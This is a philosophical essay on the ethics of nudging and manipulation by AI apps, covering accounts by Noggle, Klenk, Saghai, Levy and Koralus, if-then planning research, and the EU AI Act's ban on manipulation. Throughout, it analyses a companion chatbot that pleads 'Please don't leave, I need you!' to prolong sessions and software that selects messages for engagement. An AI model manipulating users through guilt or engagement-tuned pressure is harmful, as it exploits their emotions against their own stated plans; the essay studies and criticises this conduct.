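Suppose the woman who scrolls at midnight tells a companion app at eleven that she is going to sleep. The app replies "Please don't leave, I need you!" and she stays for another ten minutes. Many people would think that the company had wronged her, even though she lost very little sleep. A common explanation is *bypassing*, which means influencing what someone does without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. The argument runs as follows:

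1. An influence respects a person only if it engages their capacity to weigh reasons.
2. Influence through automatic motivation does not engage that capacity.
3. Therefore, such influence is wrong unless something justifies it.

The conclusion also needs the fairly uncontroversial assumption that failing to respect someone requires a justification.

Premise 1 draws on Immanuel Kant's view that we must not treat people as mere things. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators are interested in reasons only as "causal levers". Someone who wanted the woman to stay could tell her why staying would be good for her, but trying one plea after another until something works treats her more like a machine with buttons.

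The conclusion leaves room for exceptions. Suppose a friend makes someone feel guilty to stop them going back to an abusive partner. The friend may be right to do this, but it would have been better to find another way. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something is wrong with it even if other considerations outweigh that wrong. A footballer who feints to one side also misleads an opponent, but does nothing wrong, because feinting is part of the game.

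### Harmless influences

A nurse's warm tone can make a nervous patient more willing to be vaccinated, and a tidy room can put a guest at ease. Neither gives the person a reason to think about, but neither seems disrespectful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a date, which creates a good impression even though one outfit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like. If premise 1 were true, much ordinary courtesy would need a justification.

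A defender of the premise could reply that feelings can respond to reasons. The patient relaxes because the nurse is kind, and kindness is some evidence that a person can be trusted. But a con artist's warmth has the same effect, so we would still need a way to tell acceptable appeals to emotion from unacceptable ones, which the idea of bypassing was supposed to provide.

It is better to weaken the premise and say that an influence might respect people as long as it does not make them worse at weighing reasons. The philosopher Jason Hanna similarly defines at least some manipulation as the deliberate use of non-rational influences that make deliberation worse. The nurse's tone leaves the patient just as able to ask about side effects, and perhaps more willing to. The companion's plea, however, turns the woman's attention from the next morning to the feelings of an app.

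The weaker premise is much more plausible, but it cannot support the original conclusion. To show that an influence is wrong, a critic now has to show that it interferes with someone's reasoning, not just that it works through habit or feeling. The critic also has to say which reasons count, since what is good for a person can differ from what they care about. In the woman's case, the reasons that count are fairly easy to identify because she has just said what she means to do.

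### Whether nudges give people reasons

Premise 2 is also open to doubt. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that nudges usually work by giving people reasons. He counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, even if the person is unaware of it. For example, someone who takes a default as implied advice is responding to a reason, because following a recommendation is often sensible.

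Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient. Some had to decide whether to order a CT scan, and 54% did. Others read that an emergency doctor had already ordered the scan but it had not yet been done, and 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias, because they thought the decision should depend only on the clinical facts. Levy replies that another doctor's judgement is itself evidence about what the patient needs.

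People also rely more on defaults when they are tired or busy. Levy points out that someone who is temporarily less able to judge has good reason to lean more on advice, so this reliance need not be laziness.

Elections are a harder case for this view. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, even where officials draw the order by lot. Levy accepts that position is a bad reason to vote for anyone, but suggests that voters mistake it for a recommendation, through a process that normally responds to real ones. On this view, a bad default can undermine someone's autonomy in the same way as a lie, by giving them a bad reason.

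The best reply is that people do not always treat a default as advice. An employee who stays in a pension plan through inertia is not following anyone's advice. Levy's definition of reasoning is also very broad. The woman swipes to the next video partly because earlier videos were often interesting, so her habit arguably responds to a reason too. If that counts as reasoning, hardly any influence bypasses reasoning and premise 2 is false, but we still would not know whether the app is treating her well.

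Levy's test is whether the reasons offered are good. "Please don't leave, I need you!" gives the woman a reason to stay, namely that someone needs her, but that is almost certainly false. The plea therefore looks bad even if it fully engages her reasoning.

People can be manipulated even when they reason well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when nudged, because many rules of thumb are good and people can set them aside when they see a better way. But designers can rely on this good reasoning to serve their own ends. For example, a company that knows customers sensibly trust its recommendations can recommend whatever earns it the most.

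Levy has also defended "nudges to reason" (*Nudges in a post-truth world*, 2017), which make people more responsive to evidence, for example by presenting a fact through a source that the listener will not dismiss. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. This is a reasonable defence of the technique, but a chatbot that could find the most trusted voice for each listener could also use that voice to spread falsehoods.

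### Whether people who can easily resist are still in control

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, accepts that nudges involve little or no deliberation, but argues that people can remain in control of what they do. Their capacity to weigh reasons may be ready to step in even when they are not using it. For Saghai, a person can easily resist an influence if three conditions hold:

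- They are able to notice the pressure.
- They are able to hold back the response it prompts.
- Neither the influence nor the situation makes it much harder for them to do these things.

People can resist a nudge without knowing about it. It may be enough to sense that what they are about to do conflicts with what they want. Saghai (2013) adds in a reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, that people can sense this conflict without conscious thought and that they often control themselves through habit.

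Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria passes Saghai's test, since a customer who wants cake can easily reach for it. Other influences leave every option open but are hard to resist, and Saghai calls these *behavioural prods*. In one experiment, researchers made people keener to eat asparagus by falsely telling them that they had loved it as children. This was hard to resist because people mistook the claim for a fact about themselves. A television advertisement that shows butterflies and happy people while a dull voice lists a drug's side effects also fails the test, because the pictures draw attention away from the warning.

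An effective nudge can still be easy to resist. It works only on people who don't resist it, but some of them, like a customer who takes the apple, may have no wish to. The woman with the phone is a harder case. Saghai's test is whether she could easily stop if she did not want to go on, but she wants the next video and also wishes she didn't. The test does not apply to people who had no preference beforehand, because they have no basis for resisting. Saghai therefore does not count creating a new preference in them as a nudge.

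The circumstances matter as much as the technique. Saghai lists fatigue, distraction, stress and time pressure among the things that weaken resistance. If the woman has just typed that she is going to sleep, she can easily see that the companion's plea conflicts with her plan. In the farewell experiments, most people who kept talking repeated that they were leaving. An hour later, when she is exhausted and absorbed in a video, she could find a much milder prompt harder to resist.

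An influence might be disrespectful even if people stay in control. A customer may find a salesman's flattery easy to ignore and still be right to resent it. Saghai does not deny this. How much an influence controls people is one morally relevant fact about it, and it matters most for choices that shape a person's life. Saghai's argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that nudges take away people's control, but it does not show that a nudge is acceptable.

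### Whether influence is excusable because it is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging partly by arguing that people who present options cannot avoid influencing choices. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a doctor describing an operation has to mention either the survivors or the deaths first. Since the arrangement will affect people anyway, the designer may as well choose one that helps them.

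The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps them out of the door just as it closes. Jones is not excused for this bump just because some bumping was unavoidable.

The story shows that a designer cannot defend an arrangement just by saying that there had to be one. But because Jones harms the rival for selfish reasons, it does not show that deliberate influence is itself wrong. Few people would object if Jones had used the crush to steer a distracted passenger away from the closing door. Whether the influence is wrong therefore depends on why the designer chose the arrangement and what it does to people.

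Levy supports Thaler and Sunstein by pointing out that leaving things to chance does not protect autonomy. A customer who buys chocolate because it happens to be by the till exercises no more autonomy than one who buys fruit because a manager put it there. This is a good argument against preferring accidental arrangements to helpful designs. But an adaptive nudge, unlike an accidental arrangement, adjusts when people learn to ignore it.

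Companies could easily avoid many of the choices they make about software. A video app has to show something first, but it does not have to start the next video automatically or send a notification at eleven at night. A companion app has to respond to a goodbye somehow, if only with silence, but the company could have it say "Sleep well" instead of pleading with the user to stay.

### Four accounts of manipulation

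If the bypassing argument fails as it stands, critics need another way to explain what is wrong with the companion's plea. Most would call it manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that people are unaware of and could not easily notice even if they tried to understand their decision. They think manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. This explains why people worry about software whose workings they can't see.

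However, some manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also describes a worker competing for promotion who drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, offers them drinks and makes no secret of hoping for a relapse. The colleague can still crave a drink while seeing what the worker is doing.

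**Trickery.** In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The test is whether the influencer thinks it falls short. The father in Klenk's example believes his daughter ought to feel guilty, so on this account he is not manipulating her, even if her guilt is misplaced. The account also does not easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which can work without making anyone believe or feel anything inappropriate.

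Noggle has since proposed a broader account, in which manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. One such mistake is acting against one's own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. This covers both the recovering alcoholic and a woman whose phone keeps her watching when she thinks she ought to be asleep. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works through akrasia, or that the badness of a mistake explains why people feel violated when they discover the manipulation.

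One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this covers only influences that produce behaviour with no input from deliberation. Few real influences do this, and even a guilt trip usually gives the person something to think about. On a loose reading, it covers any non-rational influence on a decision, including dressing up for a date.

**Indifference.** Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative if it has a goal and the influencer did not choose the method in order to show people their reasons. Klenk once called this carelessness but dropped the word because many manipulators plan very carefully. They are indifferent to whether their method helps the other person see a reason.

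Klenk illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because sound arguments win votes. If lies worked better, the politician would lie. Klenk thinks the politician is manipulating the voters, even though the arguments engage their reason.

### How the accounts judge four cases

The table applies each account to four kinds of influence: automatic enrolment in a pension, a chatbot message meant to make the user feel guilty for leaving, a reminder the user asked for, and a friendly tone that makes conversations longer.

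| | Pension default | Guilt-laden goodbye | Requested reminder | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden influence** | Only if staff could not easily notice its effect | No, because the plea is obvious | No | Yes, if users could not easily notice its effect |
| **Trickery** | Only if the employer means to mislead staff about the plan | Yes, if the company regards the guilt as misplaced | No | Only if the company means to mislead users, for instance into thinking that the chatbot cares about them |
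| **Bypassing reason** | Yes if it works by inertia, no if staff take it as advice | No on the strict reading, yes on the loose one | No | No on the strict reading, yes on the loose one |
| **Indifference** | Yes, if the employer chose it only because it works | Yes, if the company chose it because it keeps people talking | Yes, if software picks whatever wording gets a response | Yes, if the company chose it to lengthen sessions |

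The guilt-laden goodbye is a serious problem for the hidden-influence account. The plea would still be objectionable if a notice on the screen explained what the account's defenders could say is hidden, namely the company's commercial motive and the tests it used to choose the plea. Defaults also work about as well when people know about them, so secrecy does not seem to explain why they work.

Whether the pension default is manipulative depends on different facts under each account, such as what staff could notice, what they came to believe, why they stayed in the plan, or why the employer chose this method. An employer who picked automatic enrolment purely because inertia is powerful would count as a manipulator under Klenk's account, even if the plan was excellent and the employer wanted staff to have a comfortable retirement. Some people will accept that result, since it can be wrong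 to manipulate people for their own good, but others will think it stretches the word "manipulator" too far.

The requested reminder raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the woman asks an app to remind her to sleep, and the app tests several messages and keeps the one that most often gets her to put the phone down. It chooses the message for its effect, not for how well it reveals her reasons, so the message seems manipulative on Klenk's account. Yet the app is helping her do what she asked. Klenk might answer that her request already reflects her reasons, and that a reminder brings them back to mind. That answer works for "You wanted to be up at six", but not for a message that succeeds by frightening her about her health.

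The friendly tone shows why the purpose of an influence matters. A company might make a chatbot friendly so that people feel able to ask basic questions, or because tests showed that friendly replies added four minutes to the average session, and the chatbot's words could be identical in both cases. The indifference account distinguishes these cases better than the other accounts do, but it still has trouble with a shopkeeper who smiles out of politeness, since that smile does not reveal a reason to anyone either. Klenk accepts that the account needs to explain more clearly what revealing reasons involves, and that it risks classing too much generative AI as manipulative.

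No single account gets every case right, but two are useful for different purposes. Noggle's broader idea of inducing mistakes best describes what happens to the user. The goodbye is wrong because it is meant to make the woman feel misplaced guilt or act against her own judgement, while the reminder she asked for helps her avoid such a mistake. Klenk's idea of indifference is better for judging the company's conduct, because an outsider can find out how a company selects its messages without knowing what goes on in each user's mind. A company that never considers whether users have reason to stay is likely to induce many mistakes, even if some users are glad they stayed.

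### Whether AI changes the moral question

These accounts also apply to influence between people, who have always used guilt, flattery and good timing on one another. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that manipulation is ancient but suggests that AI may give it "a new quality", because AI systems have so much contact with people and so much information about them. Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, argues that nudging by AI is morally worse than ordinary nudging because it is more manipulative and more likely to infantilise people. Fritzen also points out that people become so used to these technologies that they stop noticing them.

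**Unequal knowledge.** Knowing a lot about someone does not make it wrong to influence them. A close friend may know the user far better than any app does, and may use that knowledge to persuade her to go to sleep. But she also knows her friend well, and can often tell when the friend is trying to influence her. She cannot see what an app has recorded, which messages it has tested on other people, or what it is designed to maximise. This makes the app's influence harder to resist, so what would be a nudge from a friend could be a prod from an app.

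The evidence that personalisation makes messages more effective is weak, so it is unclear how much difference unequal knowledge between AI systems and users makes. For now, this inequality supports caution better than it supports the claim that AI systems control people.

Saghai thinks that interference with minor everyday choices often needs little justification, because these choices hardly affect people's control over the course of their lives. This is reasonable for a cafeteria that someone visits at lunchtime, but a phone is within reach all day and often all night. Ten extra minutes on an app every evening add up to about 61 hours a year, and the same person may lose time to several apps. If we judge each message separately, none will seem important enough to complain about, so we should also judge the whole pattern of influence, including when it occurs and how often the person has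 to resist it.

**No human intends each message.** A company may give software the goal of keeping people in conversation without telling it to make them feel guilty. The software tries many replies, and pleading turns out to keep people talking. It is then unclear whether anyone has manipulated the user.

People often manipulate others without a clear plan to do so, so the absence of an intention to manipulate does not show that nobody has manipulated the user. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone wants to get their way and is reckless about how they do it. This fits a company that sets software to lengthen sessions and does not check what methods it uses.

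Klenk avoids the problem by looking at what a system is for. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if no designer intended this. YouTube's recommendation software has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects videos whether or not they give anyone a reason to watch. On Klenk's account, such a system can manipulate people even if it has no intentions. Noggle's original account is harder to apply because it requires the influencer to regard the belief or emotion as faulty, and it is doubtful that recommendation software has any view about what people ought to feel. Hanna's version avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the belief or emotion really is faulty.

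The idea of a function does not cover every case. A language model might plead with users only because it learned from novels in which abandoned lovers plead, not because anyone trained or selected it to prolong conversations. Under Klenk's account, the plea would then be an accident, although the woman would read the same words. She would still have a complaint, but it would be about negligence, since the company released the product without checking whether it pressures people.

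AI therefore does not seem to introduce a new kind of wrong, but it makes an old one easier to commit. A person who pleads with someone to stay can usually see their face and has a chance to wonder whether pleading is fair. When software selects messages by session length, the process has no point at which anyone considers fairness unless the designers add one. Otherwise, the software routinely selects what to say to people without regard to their reasons.

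This also affects whom users can blame. A company cannot foresee every reply its chatbot will give, so it deserves some leniency for an unexpected plea. But companies that test messages usually measure the results. Once a company knows that pleading keeps people from leaving, someone there has to decide whether to continue it, and that choice is intentional.

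## Whether the user's considered approval can justify the influence

A user's considered approval can justify influence through automatic motivation if they give it beforehand, it covers the method as well as the goal, and they can withdraw it. Approval given afterwards is useful evidence, but the influence itself may have produced the approval. A company's prediction that users would approve justifies very little.

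### Where the standard comes from

If a smoker asks a friend to hide their cigarettes, the friend does not wrong them by doing so, even though hiding them gives the smoker no reason to quit. We could judge software the same way and allow it to influence someone's automatic motivation if that person, on reflection, approves of both the end and the means. This considered approval is called *endorsement*.

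The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people have *second-order desires*, or desires about their own desires. Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to resist it, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought that the first takes the drug against their will, whereas the second acts on a desire they have made their own. He was writing about free will, not about influencing other people, but it seems to follow that someone who helps the unwilling addict resist, at the addict's request, is taking the addict's side.

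The other source is Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, which aims to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This test is about results, so it is a weaker requirement than endorsement. The woman who scrolls at midnight could be glad that an app got her to sleep and still object to how it did so.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, divides nudges meant to pass this test into three groups. Some help people get what they already clearly want, as a signpost does. Others help people overcome self-control problems. In the third group, people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. The woman's case belongs in the second group, where the argument from approval is strongest.

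### Habits that people build on purpose

People often use automatic motivation to carry out their own decisions. Someone who wants to take a daily pill may leave the packet beside the kettle, so that making tea becomes the cue. This may explain some of the 46% of activities that Rebar and colleagues found to be both habitual and intended.

Psychologists have studied a simple way of doing this, the *implementation intention*, or if-then plan. An ordinary intention names a goal, such as getting to bed on time. An if-then plan also names a cue and a response, such as "If it is eleven o'clock, I will stop what I am doing and get ready for bed." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe this as letting the cue control when the action starts. The person deliberates once, and should then notice the cue more easily and respond with less thought.

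The effects are smaller than they first seemed. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. At 0.27, the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. The strictest correction for publication bias reduced the figure for all outcomes to 0.15. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026) combines 42 studies of about 13,000 children and reports an effect of 0.31.

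Results also vary widely between settings. In a study of 114 women in rural England, 92% of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended one, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were already keen to go. In a trial with about 287,000 American voters, turnout was 43.8% among people assigned a call prompting them to plan their vote and 42.9% among those assigned no call. Many people in the first group never answered the phone.

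Suppose the woman asks an AI assistant to help her stop scrolling at night. It asks what usually keeps her up, and she says she loses track of time. For this problem, Nauts, Kamphorst and colleagues suggest in *Lights off, and off to bed* linking a person's plan to lamps that change colour and brightness at the bedtime they have chosen. So the woman and the assistant agree that when her bedroom lamp turns amber at a quarter to eleven, she will leave her phone in the hall. If she is still using it at eleven, the assistant may send one message.

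After a few weeks, the amber light might get her out of bed before she has thought about it. The assistant would then be bypassing her reason, but it does not seem to wrong her, because she chose the goal and the cue and can switch off the lamp. If we condemned the assistant for this, we would also have to condemn the packet beside the kettle.

It is less certain whether such a plan would get her to sleep earlier. Valshtein, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2020), in *Using mental contrasting with implementation intentions to reduce bedtime procrastination*, taught some of 383 students to imagine the benefits of going to bed on time, identify what stopped them and make an if-then plan to deal with it. The others practised positive thinking. Three weeks later, the gap between planned and actual bedtimes had shrunk by 33 minutes in the planning group and 14 minutes in the other. But the students were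 not going to bed significantly earlier, and the researchers concluded that the planning group had mostly moved their planned bedtimes later.

Sezer, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental investigation of daily mental contrasting with implementation intentions*, mistakenly describe this result as students going to sleep 33 minutes earlier. In their own week-long study of nearly 300 adults, some people made a plan every day and others only once. The researchers counted only nights when people expected to suffer for a late bedtime and had no good reason for one, such as illness. On average, people who planned daily went to bed 20 minutes later than they had chosen, and the others 36 minutes later. The daily planners' delay could also have been shorter because they chose more realistic bedtimes.

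### Whether there is a considered self to ask

*Nudge* treats a choice as bad if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, mistakes come from the shell, and correcting for them would reveal what the inner agent wants. The paper objects that economists who reason this way assume the inner agent is rational without giving any account of its psychology.

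Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and then asked what they would sell it for valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for the wording to make so much difference, but nothing shows which price is the mistake.

In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Even if we imagine a worker with perfect attention and self-control, we cannot tell whether that worker would prefer an apple or a Mars bar. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when someone pays more than necessary for the same electricity. But in most choices about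 food or free time, the options have no objective ranking.

This is a strong objection to any company that claims to have worked out its users' "true" preferences from their data. It also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model if we treat the considered self as a real part of the user rather than a simplifying assumption.

Endorsement does not require a hidden self, because it depends on a judgement the person has actually made. The woman only needs to have considered this lamp and this bedtime and decided that she wants them, even if she has no complete and consistent ranking of every way to spend an evening. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* likewise accepts that people construct their preferences while choosing, and defends a way of identifying bad choices that does not rely on "purified" preferences.

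One reason to give her judgement at dinner more weight than her wish at midnight is that the judgement takes the wish into account. She knows from many nights' experience that she will want to keep scrolling, and she asks for help anyway. At midnight, she is usually not thinking about the morning. If she does think about it and still prefers to watch another episode, she has changed her mind, and her earlier request loses much of its authority. Being calm at dinner is not enough to give her judgement more weight, since a worker who has just eaten is calm about snacks but has no special insight into what a hungry person should eat. In the snack experiment, neither choice takes the other into account, so we cannot use considered approval to decide between them.

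### When feelings are wiser than judgement

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. But when he meets men hunting for runaways, he cannot do it. He lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for being weak.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim. Through their time together, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself. This is a good moral reason to protect him, though Huck would never put it that way. His feelings respond to something that his considered judgement misses. Approval is therefore not always enough to justify influence, since a helper who strengthened Huck's resolve to turn Jim in would have done wrong even if Huck had asked for the help.

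One reply is that Huck can approve only of what happens to himself, and returning Jim to slavery mainly affects Jim, who has agreed to nothing. But feelings can also be wiser than judgement when nobody else is involved. Arpaly (2000) describes Emily, who has always believed she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and sad. The work does not suit her talents, and she has little in common with the people who enjoy it. She notices these things but ignores them when she thinks about her career. One day she leaves on impulse, calls herself lazy, and feels a relief she cannot explain.

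If Emily had asked an assistant to keep her at her desk, it might have kept her there for years. But it would be presumptuous for software to refuse her request on the assumption that it understood her better than she did. People are entitled to make mistakes about their own careers and bedtimes. The assistant could respect Emily's decision and still tell her that she had ignored its reminders for a month, and ask whether she wanted to continue.

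The same applies to the woman. Her approval gives the assistant permission to help, but her resistance may still mean something. If she ignores the amber lamp every night, the cue may be too weak, or the hour after eleven may be the only one she has to herself. A system that responded only by finding a stronger cue would lose the chance to discover the second reason.

### Preferences people think they ought to have

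Someone who tells an app that they want to sleep more and watch less television may be describing the person they think they should be. For example, the students in Valshtein and colleagues' study were at first going to bed an average of 103 minutes later than they said they intended. After thinking about what stood in their way, those in the planning group mostly changed the intention. Software that enforced the bedtimes they first intended would have held them to a judgement they gave up after a short exercise.

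Sezer and colleagues also asked people why they wanted to go to bed on time. Those who felt pressured to, or would have been ashamed not to, tended to stay up longer past their intended bedtime. Daily planning may have helped these people more than others, although the main analysis could not rule out that it made no difference. If it did help them more, planning would work best for people whose goal is least clearly their own.

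However, wanting to live up to an ideal is not insincere, and many second-order desires take this form. The test is whether the person is willing to give something up to be held to the ideal. People in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues who were willing to pay for limits on their phone use pass this test.

Specific questions also help. Almost everyone will say yes to "Do you want to sleep better?", but someone asked "Should your phone stop playing videos at eleven tonight?" has to think about what they would miss. This is another reason endorsement should cover the means as well as the end.

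### Approval that the influence produces

Suppose a companion app has used emotional pleas to keep the woman talking past eleven every night for three months. Asked whether she approves, she may say the conversations are now the best part of her day. If the app had wished her good night each time instead, she might now be just as pleased to be sleeping well. This is Sunstein's third group, people who would be content with either result, so her approval cannot show which of the two the company should have chosen.

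In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) raises a broader form of this worry. People partly discover what they value by making decisions. If AI systems help with enough of those decisions, they could change the criteria people use to judge their choices, including the choice to keep using the systems.

Some approval should count even if the influence helped to produce it. A child whose parents insist on piano lessons may grow up to love the piano, and this love is just as real even though the lessons caused it. In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed judging whether a desire is someone's own by how it developed. Roughly, it is their own if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it.

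The woman could apply this test by learning how the company chose its messages. She might find out that it tried several pleas and kept the one that lengthened sessions the most. If this makes her feel used, her earlier approval depended on not knowing. If she still approves, that gives some justification for the influence, but she is judging after three months of attachment, so it is safer to rely on what she agreed to before the influence began.

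### Approval before, after and predicted

The phrase "as judged by themselves" leaves open when people do the judging. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the phrase, and that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. When software influences the same person night after night, what that person's approval can justify depends heavily on when they give it.

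**Approval beforehand** can justify methods that would otherwise be objectionable, much as consent justifies surgery, but it covers only what the person understood. The woman agreed to an amber lamp and one message. If the software later switches to guilt because it works better, her agreement does not cover that, even though the goal is still the one she chose. Telling the assistant to do whatever works would not have helped much, because she could not have foreseen what that would include. Adaptive nudges are therefore particularly hard to approve in advance, and the more freedom the software has to invent new methods, the less her original approval covers.

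She may also change her mind. If she tells the assistant to stop, it should normally obey. Scrolling past its message does not withdraw her approval, because scrolling is the behaviour she wanted help with. She could ask the assistant in advance to ignore instructions to stop, as Odysseus ordered his sailors to keep him tied to the mast while he listened to the Sirens. This can be legitimate if she asks for it explicitly, it lasts only a short time, and she can still use the phone in an emergency. The assistant should not assume she wants this just because she finds it hard to stop scrolling.

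**Approval afterwards** cannot give permission for influence that has already happened. If someone reads a friend's diary and then gives good advice, the friend may be grateful for the advice, but their privacy was still violated. Later approval can show that the influence did some good, and it can be a reason to forgive. It can also give permission for future influence. If the woman learns on Monday how the assistant got her to sleep on Sunday, and asks it to do the same again, she has approved Monday night's influence in advance. But a company should be careful about generalising from such answers, because the users it can still ask are mostly those who kept using the assistant.

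**Predicted approval** is the weakest of these. Doctors rely on it to treat unconscious patients because they cannot ask them, whereas an app can usually ask its users. Prediction is reasonable when a choice is too minor to ask about and the user can easily reverse it, as with a screen's initial brightness. It is a poor basis for deciding how to influence someone's sleep or friendships. An average can also hide wide disagreement. Allcott and colleagues found that many people did not want to change their phone use, so a company that predicted its users would welcome limits on it would be wrong about many of them. A company that profits from longer sessions also has a motive to predict that users would approve of them.

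### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, would prefer AI agents not to steer people at all. People need help with the growing number of decisions they face, but if software frames those decisions for them, they may stop governing their own lives. Koralus suggests that an AI agent should behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the important questions about a subject but does not try to persuade them of a particular answer. A student who disagrees with the tutor may have learned just as much.

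The goal is what Koralus calls *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgement is in this state if considering further relevant questions would not change it. They don't have to consider every such question, which would be impossible. For example, someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after an hour's thought. If the delivery app displays a large banner about today's most popular dishes, they may order one of those instead for fear of missing out. They would not defend that reason on reflection, so the banner has moved them away from equilibrium, even if everything on it is true.

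Koralus holds that a change of mind can be a person's own even if someone else asked the question that led to it. This avoids some of the difficulties with approval, because the agent doesn't need to know what the user "truly" prefers and can help people examine feelings they have been ignoring. If an assistant had asked Emily why she dreaded going to the laboratory, she might have understood sooner why she wanted to leave.

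But questions can also steer. A companion that asks "Won't you be lonely if you go?" pressures the user, and even an honest tutor's views affect which questions they raise. Koralus recognises both points and answers that the system itself must be trying to reach well-founded judgements and to help the user do the same. This requirement is sensible, but users would find it hard to check whether a system meets it. Koralus describes features the system should have, including strong privacy and user control, but does not test such a system.

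The proposal also helps less when people already know what they think. At midnight, the woman's opinion about sleep is settled. She lacks an impulse strong enough to make her put the phone down, and a conversation about her values would keep her awake even longer.

Koralus doubts that anyone would choose to buy an agent that showed them gruesome health warnings they disliked, and concludes that many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the system. Koralus may be right about gruesome warnings, but people do choose to restrict themselves, for example by buying alarm clocks and setting limits on their phones.

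One of Koralus's examples suggests how to combine questions with cues. A person who has stocked their fridge with care can eat from it without much thought and will usually make a choice they would stand by. If it contains mainly cake and champagne, their easiest choices will be ones they would reject on reflection. Stocking the fridge well arranges cues in advance so that automatic behaviour follows considered judgement. The woman's assistant could do something similar by asking its questions over dinner and using the lamp as a cue at night.

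It would have to repeat the questions from time to time. Koralus worries that people who rely on defaults may become less able to adapt when their circumstances change. If the lamp worked so well that the woman stopped thinking about her bedtime, she might still be going to bed at eleven for an early job she had left a year before.

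## What law and design can require of AI systems that nudge

European Union law bans manipulation by AI systems only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a few extra minutes of conversation would rarely meet that condition. Consumer and platform law may cover more cases, but the EU's case against TikTok is unfinished and its proposed Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. Designers can do more than the law requires by letting users choose both the goal and the methods, though this has drawbacks for the company and sometimes for the user.

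### The four elements of the AI Act's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned manipulation since 2 February 2025. That month the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on this and the other practices the Act bans. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to a Commission official quoted in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. The adopted version, the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dates from 29 July 2025.

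A system breaks the ban only if it meets all four elements of the final text:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion.** The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. **Impaired decision.** The system does this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
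4. **Significant harm.** The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. An effect is enough to satisfy the second element. This matters for a companion app whose software learned by trial and error that pleading keeps people talking.

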